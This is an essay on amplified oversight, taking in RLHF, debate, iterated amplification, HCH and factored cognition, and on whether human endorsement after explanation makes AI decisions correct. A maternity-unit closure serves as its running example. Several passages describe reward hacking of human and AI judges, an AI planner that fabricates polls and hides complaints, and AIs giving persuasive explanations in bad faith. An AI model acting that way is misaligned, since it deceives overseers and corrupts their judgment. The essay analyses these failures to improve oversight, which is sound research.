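# Endorsement After Explanation as a Test for AI Decisions That Humans Cannot Judge

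## The problem and the proposed test

The endorsement criterion is a proposed test for AI decisions that no human can assess unaided. Under the criterion, such a decision is correct if a human would endorse it after hearing the best available explanation. Few researchers put it in those words, but something close to it underlies several proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Such proposals, known as amplified oversight or scalable oversight, use AI help so that a human can give sound feedback on work beyond unaided human judgment. They exist because the standard way of training AI systems on human opinion gets less reliable as the work gets harder to judge.

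### Training on human ratings

That standard way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, often two answers to the same request, and mark which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, says this method is appealing because rating an answer is cheaper and easier than writing a good one, and because a comparison between two answers provides information that a single example answer lacks.

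This procedure trains the model to get high ratings, and a rating is only as reliable as the rater's judgment. Even on ordinary tasks, ratings don't match quality perfectly. For instance, reward models tend to score longer answers higher, which teaches the model to write more. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may be rewarding informativeness, which often goes with length, or that tired raters may use length as a rule of thumb.

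Harder tasks can leave developers with no usable training signal. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well. Neither can evaluate a proposed transit system or economic policy. Such tasks are "beyond human scale" because one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge. Developers could wait several years and train on the results, but that is very slow. They may be tempted to use a proxy such as reported user satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard enough for that proxy may achieve it by keeping up false appearances.

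Researchers call this reward hacking. The model learns to exploit systematic errors in its judge. Random errors by raters average out with enough data, but a mistake that most raters share becomes part of what the model learns. Replacing human raters with an AI does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a model's scores from a weaker AI judge kept rising while its mathematics got worse.

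*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the worst cases as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Fuzziness is harmless when people still judge reliably, as when they recognise a bus in a picture without being able to write down exact rules for what counts as one. But human approval does not indicate correctness on a task such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system. Training on that approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

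Suppose an AI system advising a regional health service analyses a million patient records and recommends closing a maternity unit that local families like and trust. Its reason is that some women do worse there than similar women do at a larger hospital further away, a difference that shows up only across many thousands of births. No member of the health board could find or check this pattern by reading files. If the board rates the recommendation without the explanation, its ratings will reflect how people feel about the unit and how confident the report sounds. A system trained on many such ratings might well learn to recommend keeping popular units open, whether or not that is best for the mothers.

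### Three formulations of the test

The obvious remedy is to explain the decision to the board before asking what it thinks. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, similarly suggest replacing the question "do you prefer A or B?" with a question about A and B in light of some argument. They say direct answers fail because people are biased, lack knowledge, and have limited time and capacity to think. A question about medical malpractice, for example, may require knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions require more expertise than any one person has. Irving and Askell nonetheless hold that it is meaningful to speak of a right answer to such questions. They imagine a person whose biases have been pointed out in a way that helps the person avoid them, and who has all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as it takes. Alignment, meaning that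 an AI system reliably does what humans want, could then be defined by "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed".

Philosophers call that end state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are not sure that real people have one, since people do not have a rational core that is separate from their errors. They also expect some disagreements between people and cultures to survive any amount of reflection. In a talk two months later, *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) stated the goal more briefly: AI systems should reliably do what humans would still want if they understood all the consequences. On the next slide, he acknowledged that nobody can see those consequences.

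Shah and colleagues start from the AI's reasons instead of the human's limits. They count a system as misaligned when it causes harm for reasons, present in the system or its training, that its designers would not endorse. From this they derive a principle of informed oversight, under which overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always endorsed those outputs correctly. "Knew" here includes habits that training has built into the system and that the system could not put into words, much like a person's unconscious biases. Amplified oversight aims for the same thing on one output at a time. It seeks feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

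These formulations would agree on many decisions, but they can disagree. Suppose that clerks at the larger hospital had left some bad outcomes out of its records, and that the data did not reveal this. A board that knew everything the AI knew would wrongly endorse closing the maternity unit. Shah and colleagues accept this consequence. They give the example of an AI that designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties. They class such cases as mistakes and leave them to other precautions, such as testing and gradual deployment. The person Irving and Askell imagine, who has all the knowledge in the world, would know about the missing records and refuse to endorse the closure.

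The Google DeepMind version tests whether the AI acted on grounds that people can accept, while the 2019 version tests whether the decision is right. The endorsement criterion is meant to establish more, that the decision is correct, but it relies only on the best explanation available, which can contain no more than the explainer knows. It also omits the word "correctly", which is important in the principle of informed oversight. Overseers who know all the AI's reasons but weigh them badly satisfy only half of that principle.

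Hypothetical endorsement is the verdict a person would reach after a perfect explanation, while actual endorsement is the verdict a person gives after a real one. Only actual verdicts can serve as training data, and they can be wrong in two ways. The judge may accept an incorrect decision (a wrong endorsement) or reject a correct one (a wrong refusal).

Hypothetical endorsement avoids both errors by definition, but anyone can claim it without asking the people concerned. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that helps to plan a city and settles on the same layout for every neighbourhood. It has information that most people would dislike the plan, but it acts on the assumption that they would agree "if they knew better". So it fabricates polls that show support and hides the complaints. One possible explanation on their list is that the model has information showing that people would still object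 if they had all the relevant facts. The claim of hypothetical endorsement would then be false, and the AI would never have honestly asked the people who could have exposed it.

### Debate and amplification

Amplified oversight tries to bring the actual verdict closer to the hypothetical one by having AI systems do much of the explaining. The best-known scheme is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed while at OpenAI. Its rules are short:

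1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, on an instruction such as to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing".
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

Once training is over, the developers need only the opening answer. The debate itself can stop.

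The standard illustration is a person who wants to know where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bali now looks impossible, but Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that is likely to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge should not stop just because they feel certain, since they might have felt certain about Bali after the opening answers and about Alaska one move later. Under optimal play, Alice also cannot switch from Alaska to Hawaii without conceding, because switching admits that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

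This debate leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice. The complete case for Bali would be a tree of every point and every reply, far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and Askell trace a second path. The agent for Alaska says that Bali is too hot, and the agent for Bali replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The agent for Alaska then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the agent for Bali points out that it is January, and Bali wins again. The judge does not need to see both paths. If the agent for Alaska is a strong player and chose the passport objection as its best chance of winning, its defeat on that path is evidence that it would have lost on the others.

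All this depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues explicitly treat as an empirical matter. If the claim is true, an honest agent can beat a dishonest one in front of a judge who knows much less than either, and in an idealised mathematical version a limited judge can settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone. If it is false, training will produce skilled liars. Irving and Askell also expect debate to work when the judge's reasoning ability and good character are above some threshold, and to amplify the judge's biases when they are below it.

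In the maternity unit case, a second AI would argue for keeping the unit open. The board would then have to settle only the point on which the two systems finally disagreed, rather than absorb a million records. That point might be whether the comparison had matched women by age and earlier complications. Shah and colleagues give a similar example of a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but a rival AI need only find the few lines that defeat the client's purpose, and a person can then judge those lines quickly.

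In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI answer those, and the person combines the replies. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. At the start the copies answer at random and the person does all the work. Once the AI can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the AI learns in turn. If all goes well, the AI ends up approximating a vast team of copies of the person, which researchers idealise as HCH, "humans consulting HCH". The process uses no outside measure of a good answer; the standard is implicit in how the person combines the replies. Strictly speaking, nobody in this version endorses anything, because the person composes the answer. In the variant that Irving presented in 2019, the AI proposes the answer and the human scores it after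 asking subquestions, which is much closer to the endorsement criterion. A board member might ask how often the unit transfers women in labour, and how similar women fare at the larger hospital, before scoring the recommendation.

### What every version has to fix

The one-line statement of the criterion leaves several choices open, including who the judge should be. Irving and Askell mostly speak of a single individual, because they consider the problem hard enough with one. Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge weaker than the system in training. This substitution matters because Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate made human judges more accurate but gave weaker AI judges no consistent benefit. For the maternity unit, the judge might be a board member, an obstetrician or a woman due in March,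 and there is little reason to expect the same verdict from each.

The test also needs an explainer. The AI that made the recommendation has the best access to the reasons for it, but Shah and colleagues warn that AIs left to write explanations for people may write convincing ones in bad faith. Debate therefore splits the explaining between that AI and an opponent. A human expert could also explain the recommendation, but would leave out whatever they could not follow.

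"Best available explanation" is the hardest phrase to define. It cannot mean the most convincing explanation, since a deceptive one can be convincing. It is also not safe to assume that adding more of the AI's own account improves an explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people relied too much on an AI fact-checking assistant when it displayed its explanation, confidence and label for each claim, but their trust was better placed when it displayed only search results and evidence. Defining the best explanation as the kind that most often leads judges to the right verdict would require someone to know the right verdicts already, which the criterion was supposed to supply.

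The timing of the verdict also matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much oversight research collects verdicts as a training signal, whereas after deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A wrong endorsement in training teaches the AI a bad habit, while one by the health board closes a good maternity unit. The board could also approve the closure on the day of the presentation, doubt it after a week's thought, and change its mind again after seeing two years of birth outcomes.

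Endorsement can also mean more than one thing. A debate judge only picks the better of two answers, so Bali can beat Alaska without being a good holiday if neither agent thought of Portugal. A board member may believe the analysis is right, or may have found no fault in it and feel unable to vote against it. Irving and Askell would have an aligned system default to inaction or further human deliberation when a question depends on disagreement between people, which suggests that "not yet" should be a possible verdict. But women will keep giving birth at the maternity unit while the board deliberates, and if the AI is right, some of them will come to harm.

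## Whether endorsement makes a decision correct or only indicates that it is

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love a pious act because it is pious, or whether the act is pious because the gods love it. The same question arises about the endorsement criterion. On the evidential reading, a decision is correct or incorrect on other grounds, and endorsement is only evidence of which it is. On the constitutive reading, endorsement under the right conditions makes the decision correct.

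The decision about the maternity unit involves a question of fact and a question of value. The factual question is whether women have more complications there than similar women have at the larger hospital, and the answer does not depend on what the health board thinks. The value question is how much a short journey and familiar midwives should count against a small difference in risk. If everyone concerned fully understood the choice and still preferred the local unit, it would be odd to insist that they had made a mistake. The constitutive reading is much more plausible for the value question, but a single vote on closing the unit covers both questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly argues that when people label something "better or worse" for training data, their labels mix facts with values in a way that developers cannot cleanly separate.

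### Where the constitutive reading comes from

Reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls described in 1971, starts from a person's considered judgments, the moral judgments they make while reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The person looks for general principles that would explain these judgments, then revises principles or judgments until they agree. Rawls favoured a wide version, though he doubted that anyone could complete it. In this version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

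Reflective equilibrium is compatible with either answer to Socrates's question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, some moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, treat the result as evidence of those truths. Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose them. To conclude from the method that endorsement makes a decision correct, one must also assume that being right consists only in surviving the process.

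Other philosophers start from people's ability to step back from their own desires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person can have a desire and also a view about whether it should move them to act. An addict may crave a drug but want not to act on the craving. By siding with the wish to abstain, Frankfurt thought, the addict makes it more truly their own. *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (Reitsma, 2026) quotes Christine Korsgaard describing a similar moment, in which she feels a powerful impulse, brings it into view and asks, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" On her account, the desire becomes a reason if it survives this reflection. Frankfurt and Korsgaard were writing about people's own motives, not proposals from someone else, but both give reflective endorsement an authority that mere desire lacks.

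Full-information theories come closest to the endorsement criterion. They define what is good for a person by what the person would want if they knew enough. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton imagines an ordinary person, A, and A+, who is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about A's psychology and circumstances. What is good for A depends on what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007).

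Railton's wording separates what A+ would want for itself from what A+ would want for A. A+ has nothing left to learn and so doesn't need a library card, but A may badly need one. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) retells Michael Smith's example of a squash player who has lost humiliatingly and wants to hit the winner with the racket. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. The real player might become violent during the handshake, so a rational adviser would tell them to leave the court politely. Likewise, a fully informed board member might know which women could safely give birth at the local unit and keep it open for them alone. The real board cannot identify those women, so it needs to ask what that member would advise a board without this knowledge to do.

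A theory of this kind does not make value a matter of current opinion, because A can be wrong about what A+ would want. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) describes moral properties as objective, though relational. However, the passage about A+ concerns what is good for one person, and a hospital closure affects thousands.

### Why the judge should be well informed

The endorsement criterion counts only endorsement given after an explanation. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that defenders of the constitutive reading have trouble justifying such conditions. He uses the analogy of a watch. People who want to know the time have good reason to keep the battery charged, because a charged watch is more likely to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no such reason, because whatever it showed would be right, even with a dying battery.

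The same reasoning applies to the board. If its endorsement makes the closure correct, it is unclear why the board should hear the presentation before voting. The natural answer, that informed people are more likely to get it right, assumes that the correct decision is independent of the vote. Enoch considers other answers. One is that informed desires yield more plausible verdicts than uninformed ones. He replies that many theories could fit the plausible verdicts, so a theory needs some further reason in its favour. Another is that people already trust their desires more when they know more. Enoch thinks the best explanation for this is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about value. He concedes that his argument has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

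Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends subjectivism, the view that a person's desires ground what is good for them. He holds that a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option at all. For example, in a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the taster would clean their palate between samples and the organisers would vary the order. These precautions only ensure that the taster responds to the flavours as they are, so the organisers need no prior belief about which flavour should win. What each option would be like is an independent fact, but the person's desires determine which option is better for them.

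I find this a good answer for ice cream, and it carries over to some of the maternity decision.

It also indicates that the purpose of an explanation is to give the board an accurate idea of life with and without the unit. Any part of the explanation that wins votes in some other way lacks this justification. But nobody can have an accurate idea of every option at once. As Sobel had argued in earlier work, someone who has been kissed many times can no longer experience a first kiss as someone who has never been kissed would. Enoch stood by the original challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

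Jurjako offers two further replies. The first is that ordinary talk about reasons does assume independent facts, but that we should revise it, much as the science of vision led some philosophers to treat colours as partly dependent on perceivers. The second is that ordinary talk doesn't assume such facts, and here Jurjako cites surveys in which people's moral judgments do not clearly presuppose objective facts. Jurjako thinks idealization is justified either way, because it lets a theory distinguish apparent reasons from real ones.

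Reitsma would drop idealization and ground reasons in people's actual basic desires. The usual test case is a drinker who wants a gin and tonic but whose glass, unknown to them, contains petrol. The drinker's actual desire for gin is enough to explain why drinking it is a bad idea. On this simpler view, an explanation mainly helps people find out how to get what they already want, and their endorsement is evidence that the decision would achieve it.

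### Indeterminacy, circularity and passivity

A subjectivist who can justify idealizing still has to say which idealization counts. Full information may not settle a conflict between values. Two board members could know every fact about the unit and still disagree about how to weigh a shorter journey against a rare catastrophe. The order in which they learn the facts might matter too, so that a member who met bereaved parents before studying the travel figures might reach a different view from one who studied the figures first. Rawls accepted that even one person may have several equilibria, depending on where they start and how their reflection goes. If endorsement is what makes the closure correct, then the closure may be neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect.

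Trying to specify the right conditions more precisely leads to circularity. If they are whatever conditions the judge currently favours, the judge cannot be wrong about them, and someone who listens only to friends can define the correct decision as the one they would endorse after hearing only from friends. If they are the conditions the judge would favour after being idealized, we must already know what idealizing involves. Requiring the judge to approve of the process afterwards does not help much, because cult converts are often grateful for their conversion.

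The constitutive reading also faces a problem of passivity, because it gives no guidance to someone who already meets its conditions. Suppose a board member has heard everything, meets all the conditions, and is deciding whether to endorse the closure. On this reading, the closure is correct if the member would endorse it in exactly this situation. But the member has no better-informed self to consult and must make a choice. People can also refuse to defer to their idealized selves. Someone who learned that long reflection would make them indifferent to the mothers' suffering might reasonably ignore that later self's advice.

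Subjectivists can tolerate some of this vagueness, since many useful concepts have borderline cases. If every plausible idealization led the board to reject closing the unit to make room for a car park, that closure would be incorrect, even if other cases remained vague. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people who reach different equilibria should trace where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either side would now revise it. If neither would, he is willing to call both views justified.

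Jurjako returns to colour to answer the charge of circularity. A philosopher can define green by what ordinary perceivers judge to be green in normal light, then investigate separately how to tell which things are green. The comparison helps only partly, because people largely agree on what normal light is but agree much less on the normal conditions for judging whether to close a maternity unit.

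### Endorsement as evidence

Even on the constitutive reading, a real board's vote is only evidence of how it would vote under the right conditions. Both readings therefore need an account of how much an actual endorsement shows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, supplies one:

P(correct | endorsed) = P(endorsed | correct) × P(correct) ÷ [P(endorsed | correct) × P(correct) + P(endorsed | incorrect) × P(incorrect)]

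Suppose that half of an AI's decisions are correct, and that judges endorse 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. The probability that an endorsed decision is correct is then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, so endorsement raises the probability by only 10 percentage points. If the judges endorse 95% of both kinds, the probability stays at 50%. A more persuasive style of explanation could cause this change, raising the endorsement rate for correct decisions while making endorsement worthless as evidence.

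The table shows what happens with different judges, again starting from 50%.

| Correct decisions endorsed | Incorrect decisions endorsed | Probability correct after endorsement | Probability correct after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

The judges in the last row refuse to endorse four in ten correct decisions, which could do harm, but their endorsement is much stronger evidence that a decision is correct than endorsement by the generous judges in the first row. The generous judges' refusals are more informative than their endorsements.

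Adding judges helps if they make mistakes independently. With the rates in the first row, ten independent endorsements would raise the probability that the decision is correct from 50% to about 98%. But ten people who have heard the same misleading explanation are likely to make the same mistake, and in the worst case the other nine endorsements add nothing to the first.

The rates are hard to know because researchers can measure them only on decisions whose correctness they can establish some other way, while the criterion is meant for decisions that nobody can check. The rates can also change during training, because reward hacking raises the values in the second column.

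### The argument in six premises

Anyone who acts on an AI's decision because a human endorsed it after an explanation relies on something like this argument:

1. A correct decision has reasons that the AI can access.
2. An explainer can convey those reasons to a judge.
3. A judge who hears them endorses correct decisions and rejects incorrect ones.
4. The explaining does not itself create the endorsement.
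5. Judges agree, or there is a rule for when they do not.
6. Endorsement obtained in this way licenses acting on the decision.

On the evidential reading, the third premise matters most, and it can hold to varying degrees. Endorsement is some evidence as long as judges endorse correct decisions more often than incorrect ones. The first two premises explain how judges could do this. A board might also vote well by always following an AI with an excellent record, but then the record would be the evidence and the explanation would add nothing. The fourth premise matters because explanations that persuade people regardless of the merits narrow the gap between how often judges endorse correct and incorrect decisions. Disagreement between judges is a smaller problem, since it shows only that somebody is wrong, and a rule for combining votes may be enough to handle it. The sixth premise requires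 a decision about how much risk to accept. A 60% chance of being right might justify changing a clinic's opening hours, but would hardly justify closing a maternity unit.

On the constitutive reading, the third premise is true by definition for a judge in the right conditions, but it may be false for an actual judge. The AI needs access to whatever would win endorsement in those conditions, and the explainer must be able to convey enough of it to bring an actual judge close to those conditions. The fourth premise becomes indispensable, because without it an AI that was good enough at winning people over could make any of its decisions correct. Defenders of this reading must therefore say which ways of changing someone's mind count as explaining. They cannot rule out the others because they lead to incorrect decisions, since on their view no decision is correct or incorrect until the right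 conditions are specified.

They also need the fifth premise more than their opponents do. On their view, if two judges in the right conditions disagree, the same decision is both correct and incorrect, unless correctness is relative to each judge or a rule determines whose judgment counts. If correctness is relative, the sixth premise is harder to defend. The closure might be correct for the board but incorrect for a woman due in March who has heard the same explanation, and the board's endorsement would not obviously entitle it to close the unit.

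## Dividing the explanation among many people: factored cognition and HCH

The full case for closing the maternity unit rests on a million patient records, so no board member could read it all, even if the AI wrote it out perfectly. Debate deals with this by showing the judge a single path through the argument. Factored cognition divides the whole argument among many people. Someone splits the question into smaller ones, separate people answer those, and someone combines the answers. If this works, a group can check an explanation far too long for any one member to read.

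In the strict version, each part must make sense to someone who has never seen the original question. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans contrast this with ordinary teamwork, where everyone knows what the team is working on. Someone answering a subquestion of a hard physics problem, for example, doesn't need to know that it has anything to do with physics.

### Two levels of the maternity-unit decision

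Christiano and colleagues sketched such a split for the choice between two designs for a public transit system. They asked about usefulness, cost and possible risks, then divided each question again. The maternity-unit decision might divide like this:

- Do women have more complications at the unit than similar women have at the larger hospital?
  - Which women did the analysis treat as similar?
  - Do the two hospitals record complications in the same way?
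- What would women lose if the unit closed?
  - How much longer would their journeys be, and how many would give birth on the way?
  - What do they value about the unit that the larger hospital lacks?
- Could anything short of closure prevent the extra complications?
  - Which complications account for the difference?
  - Would earlier transfers or more night staff prevent those?

The person who gets the question about records does not need to know that a closure is being considered. They might check fifty admissions at each hospital against the ambulance service's logs. If fifty are too few, they can ask a thousand other people to check fifty each. Suppose they report that the larger hospital's files leave out women it later transferred. The person answering the question about complications would then report that the difference between the hospitals is smaller than the AI estimated, and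 the board would read that conclusion without seeing the logs.

The board still has to decide how many longer journeys one prevented complication is worth. None of the answers below it settles that. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI trained on many such decisions would learn these value judgments from how people combine the answers.

### HCH

HCH, "humans consulting HCH", extends the tree without limit. It is easiest to define one level at a time, for a particular person and a question Q:

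HCH₀(Q) = the person's own answer to Q

HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = the person's answer to Q when they can put other questions to HCHₙ

Full HCH removes the limit on n, so everyone consulted can consult others in turn. Each person has to pass down simpler questions than the one they received. If they pass on the same question, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. Without a limit, more than one pattern of answers can also fit the definition, including bad ones, such as a message so persuasive that everyone who receives it passes it on. A fixed number of levels avoids this. If each person asked ten questions and worked for only one day, ten levels would take about 1.1 billion working days in total, or three million years.

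Christiano proposed HCH in 2016 as his most precise description of a person's enlightened judgment, though he admitted it had plenty of problems. Enlightened judgment is usually described as what someone would say after reflecting for as long as they liked, which leaves open how they would use the time and what sort of person they would become. HCH specifies a procedure and needs only a person on an ordinary day, whose answers researchers can collect and an AI can learn to predict. It is therefore a candidate for the "right conditions" that the constitutive reading requires. However, it does not explain why a verdict reached under those conditions should have authority, and a different person at the root would give a different HCH.

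HCH also differs from one person thinking for a long time. Someone who studied maternity care for ten years would build up memories, skills and a feel for which figures to distrust. They might also get bored, or come to care about different things. The people in HCH start fresh with each question, which protects their values from such drift, but what one of them learns reaches the others only as an answer. Some researchers who favour amplification treat the comparison with long reflection as an aid to intuition. Their case depends on a large enough team of non-experts being able to match an expert.

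### Training toward HCH

Nobody can hire three million years of labour, but iterated amplification approaches HCH one round at a time. In each round, an AI learns to reproduce the answers of a person assisted by copies of it. With perfect training, the AI would learn in the first round to answer as the person would alone, which is HCH₀. In the second, it would learn to answer as the person would with help from copies of the first-round AI, which is HCH₁, and so on.

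The person's time is still scarce, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the person. It learned from recorded examples which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies, then produced most of the training data itself. They tested the method on five toy problems. In one of them, X received a scrambled list showing where each of up to 64 items moves in one step, and had to find where an item ends up after many steps. The question of where an item is after 20 steps can be split into two smaller questions, where it is after 10 steps and where 10 more steps lead from there.

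X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the experimenters say their results don't show whether people can split real problems.

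Training further complicates the endorsement criterion because it discards the tree. The finished AI answers directly, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach its answers in a different way than people did. A board that trusts such an AI relies on the quality of explanations that people worked through during training, on other questions. The board would have to build the tree again to see the reasons for this particular closure.

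### What the overseer must know

Suppose the AI has inferred from gaps in the file numbering that the larger hospital's records are incomplete. If nobody in the tree asks about the numbering, the board will give the closure a high score, and training will reinforce a recommendation that the AI had grounds to doubt. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define the property an overseer would need to rule this out, which he calls ascription universality. An overseer has it if, for any computation, the overseer's answers are at least as well informed as any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that computation.

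The word "ascribe" matters because an AI can use information without reporting it. We can infer how much a chess program values a pawn from its moves. An image classifier may depend on a curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs, even though its output doesn't mention curves. The overseer has to know this unreported information too.

Christiano defines "better informed" by whom we would believe. Let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations and 𝔼ᴬ for the overseer's. Then for any quantity X, and almost any information Φ about what the overseer and the computation each believe,

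𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ]

If we learned that the overseer expects the closure to prevent three complications a year and the AI expects twelve, we would expect about three. This gives a short argument for why training would work. Suppose the overseer scores actions by how good it expects them to be, and the AI always picks the highest-scoring one. If we trust the overseer's expectations over the AI's and our own, we must also expect the AI's choice to be the best one. Without universality the argument fails, because the AI may know something that makes the highest-scoring action a bad one.

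The argument shows only that we shouldn't expect the AI to trick the overseer. Christiano concedes that this is weaker than knowing that it can't, but he thinks it removes the original reason for worry. That seems too generous if our own judgment is poor, since an overseer could then satisfy the definition and be fooled along with us. No fixed overseer can keep up with every possible computation, so the overseer has to become more capable as the AI does and have some access to its workings. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the model at intervals during training.

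Christiano doubts that HCH would be universal if its members could receive any message, because some messages would make people behave badly. He would restrict the members to a small range of inputs on which they remain sensible. But people have some know-how that they can use only when they see a lot at once, and the restriction would stop them from using it, so HCH would again fail to be universal. Christiano thinks this conflict is probably manageable, but much of the criticism of factored cognition amounts to doubt that it is.

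### Whether hard questions divide

A midwife with twenty years at the unit may sense which labours are about to go wrong. Some of what she has learned may be impossible to put into words, but even the part she could write down took one person years to piece together, and a thousand people with a day each may never manage it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, put a sharper version to Christiano. He imagined copies of someone who knows arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stops work for good when the day ends. He asked how any number of them could invent a method that uses second derivatives to train neural networks, since none would work long enough to understand calculus. They might still produce the method by carrying out the steps of a larger program, as the man in John Searle's Chinese room produces Chinese sentences by following rules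 without understanding Chinese. But then their good intentions would offer no protection against a harmful program, because none of them could tell what the program was for.

This is a serious problem for the endorsement criterion, because everyone in the tree could correctly endorse their own small step while nobody understood why the decision was right, and so nobody endorsed it in that sense. Only the board member at the top sees the recommendation, and that person's endorsement depends on answers they cannot check unaided.

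Christiano agreed that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning, but argued that harmful aims come from particular pressures in how developers build and train a system. The task is therefore to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. He thought people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and described the remaining disagreement as being about whether thinking can be divided, which experiments could settle. Christiano and colleagues add that the division need not be efficient. If ten copies of an AI together do 10% better than one, that improvement is enough to train on.

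The research organisation Ought (2018) began running such experiments with people. It built a web app called Mosaic for splitting questions into trees, and another called Relay that let people organise the work as they liked. In the relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone new. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. After 48 hours of work in total, the volunteers had solved four of the 40 problems they started.

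One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. Players made progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, and that nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. The players also worked in sequence on a shared document, whereas HCH divides the work into separate branches. The experiment is better evidence about how hard it is to hand over unfinished work than about whether HCH would succeed.

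John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, cites the relay result to argue that most hard problems don't factor well. Defenders of HCH reply that they had in mind much larger trees, with software that reuses answers and suggests ways to split questions, and never expected a few dozen unaided people to solve hard problems this way. That is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute with any experiment anyone could afford to run.

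Language models have made larger trees practical. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, from a very small one with 494 million parameters to a frontier system. All nine scored the same on the subtasks that the experimenters could separate out, but the stronger models still did better on the one task that did not decompose. Splitting a task can also add work without improving accuracy. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a model that reasoned through school mathematics problems in a single pass got 93.2% right, while a method that planned subtasks and carried them out in separate calls got 92.3% and used six times as much text. These scores measure only whether the answers were right, and a board might accept six times as much text to get an answer in parts that it could check.

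### Errors that compound

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, and each step has a 1% chance of error. The chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The longest relay, a chain of 41 players, failed partly because one wrong line of code, which nobody could find in ten minutes, survived to the end.

The usual reply is to have several people or models do each step and compare. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small language model chose each move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by three votes. It made no mistakes. If one wrong answer competes with the right one, and each call is right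 with probability p, the chance that the right answer wins by a lead of k votes is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

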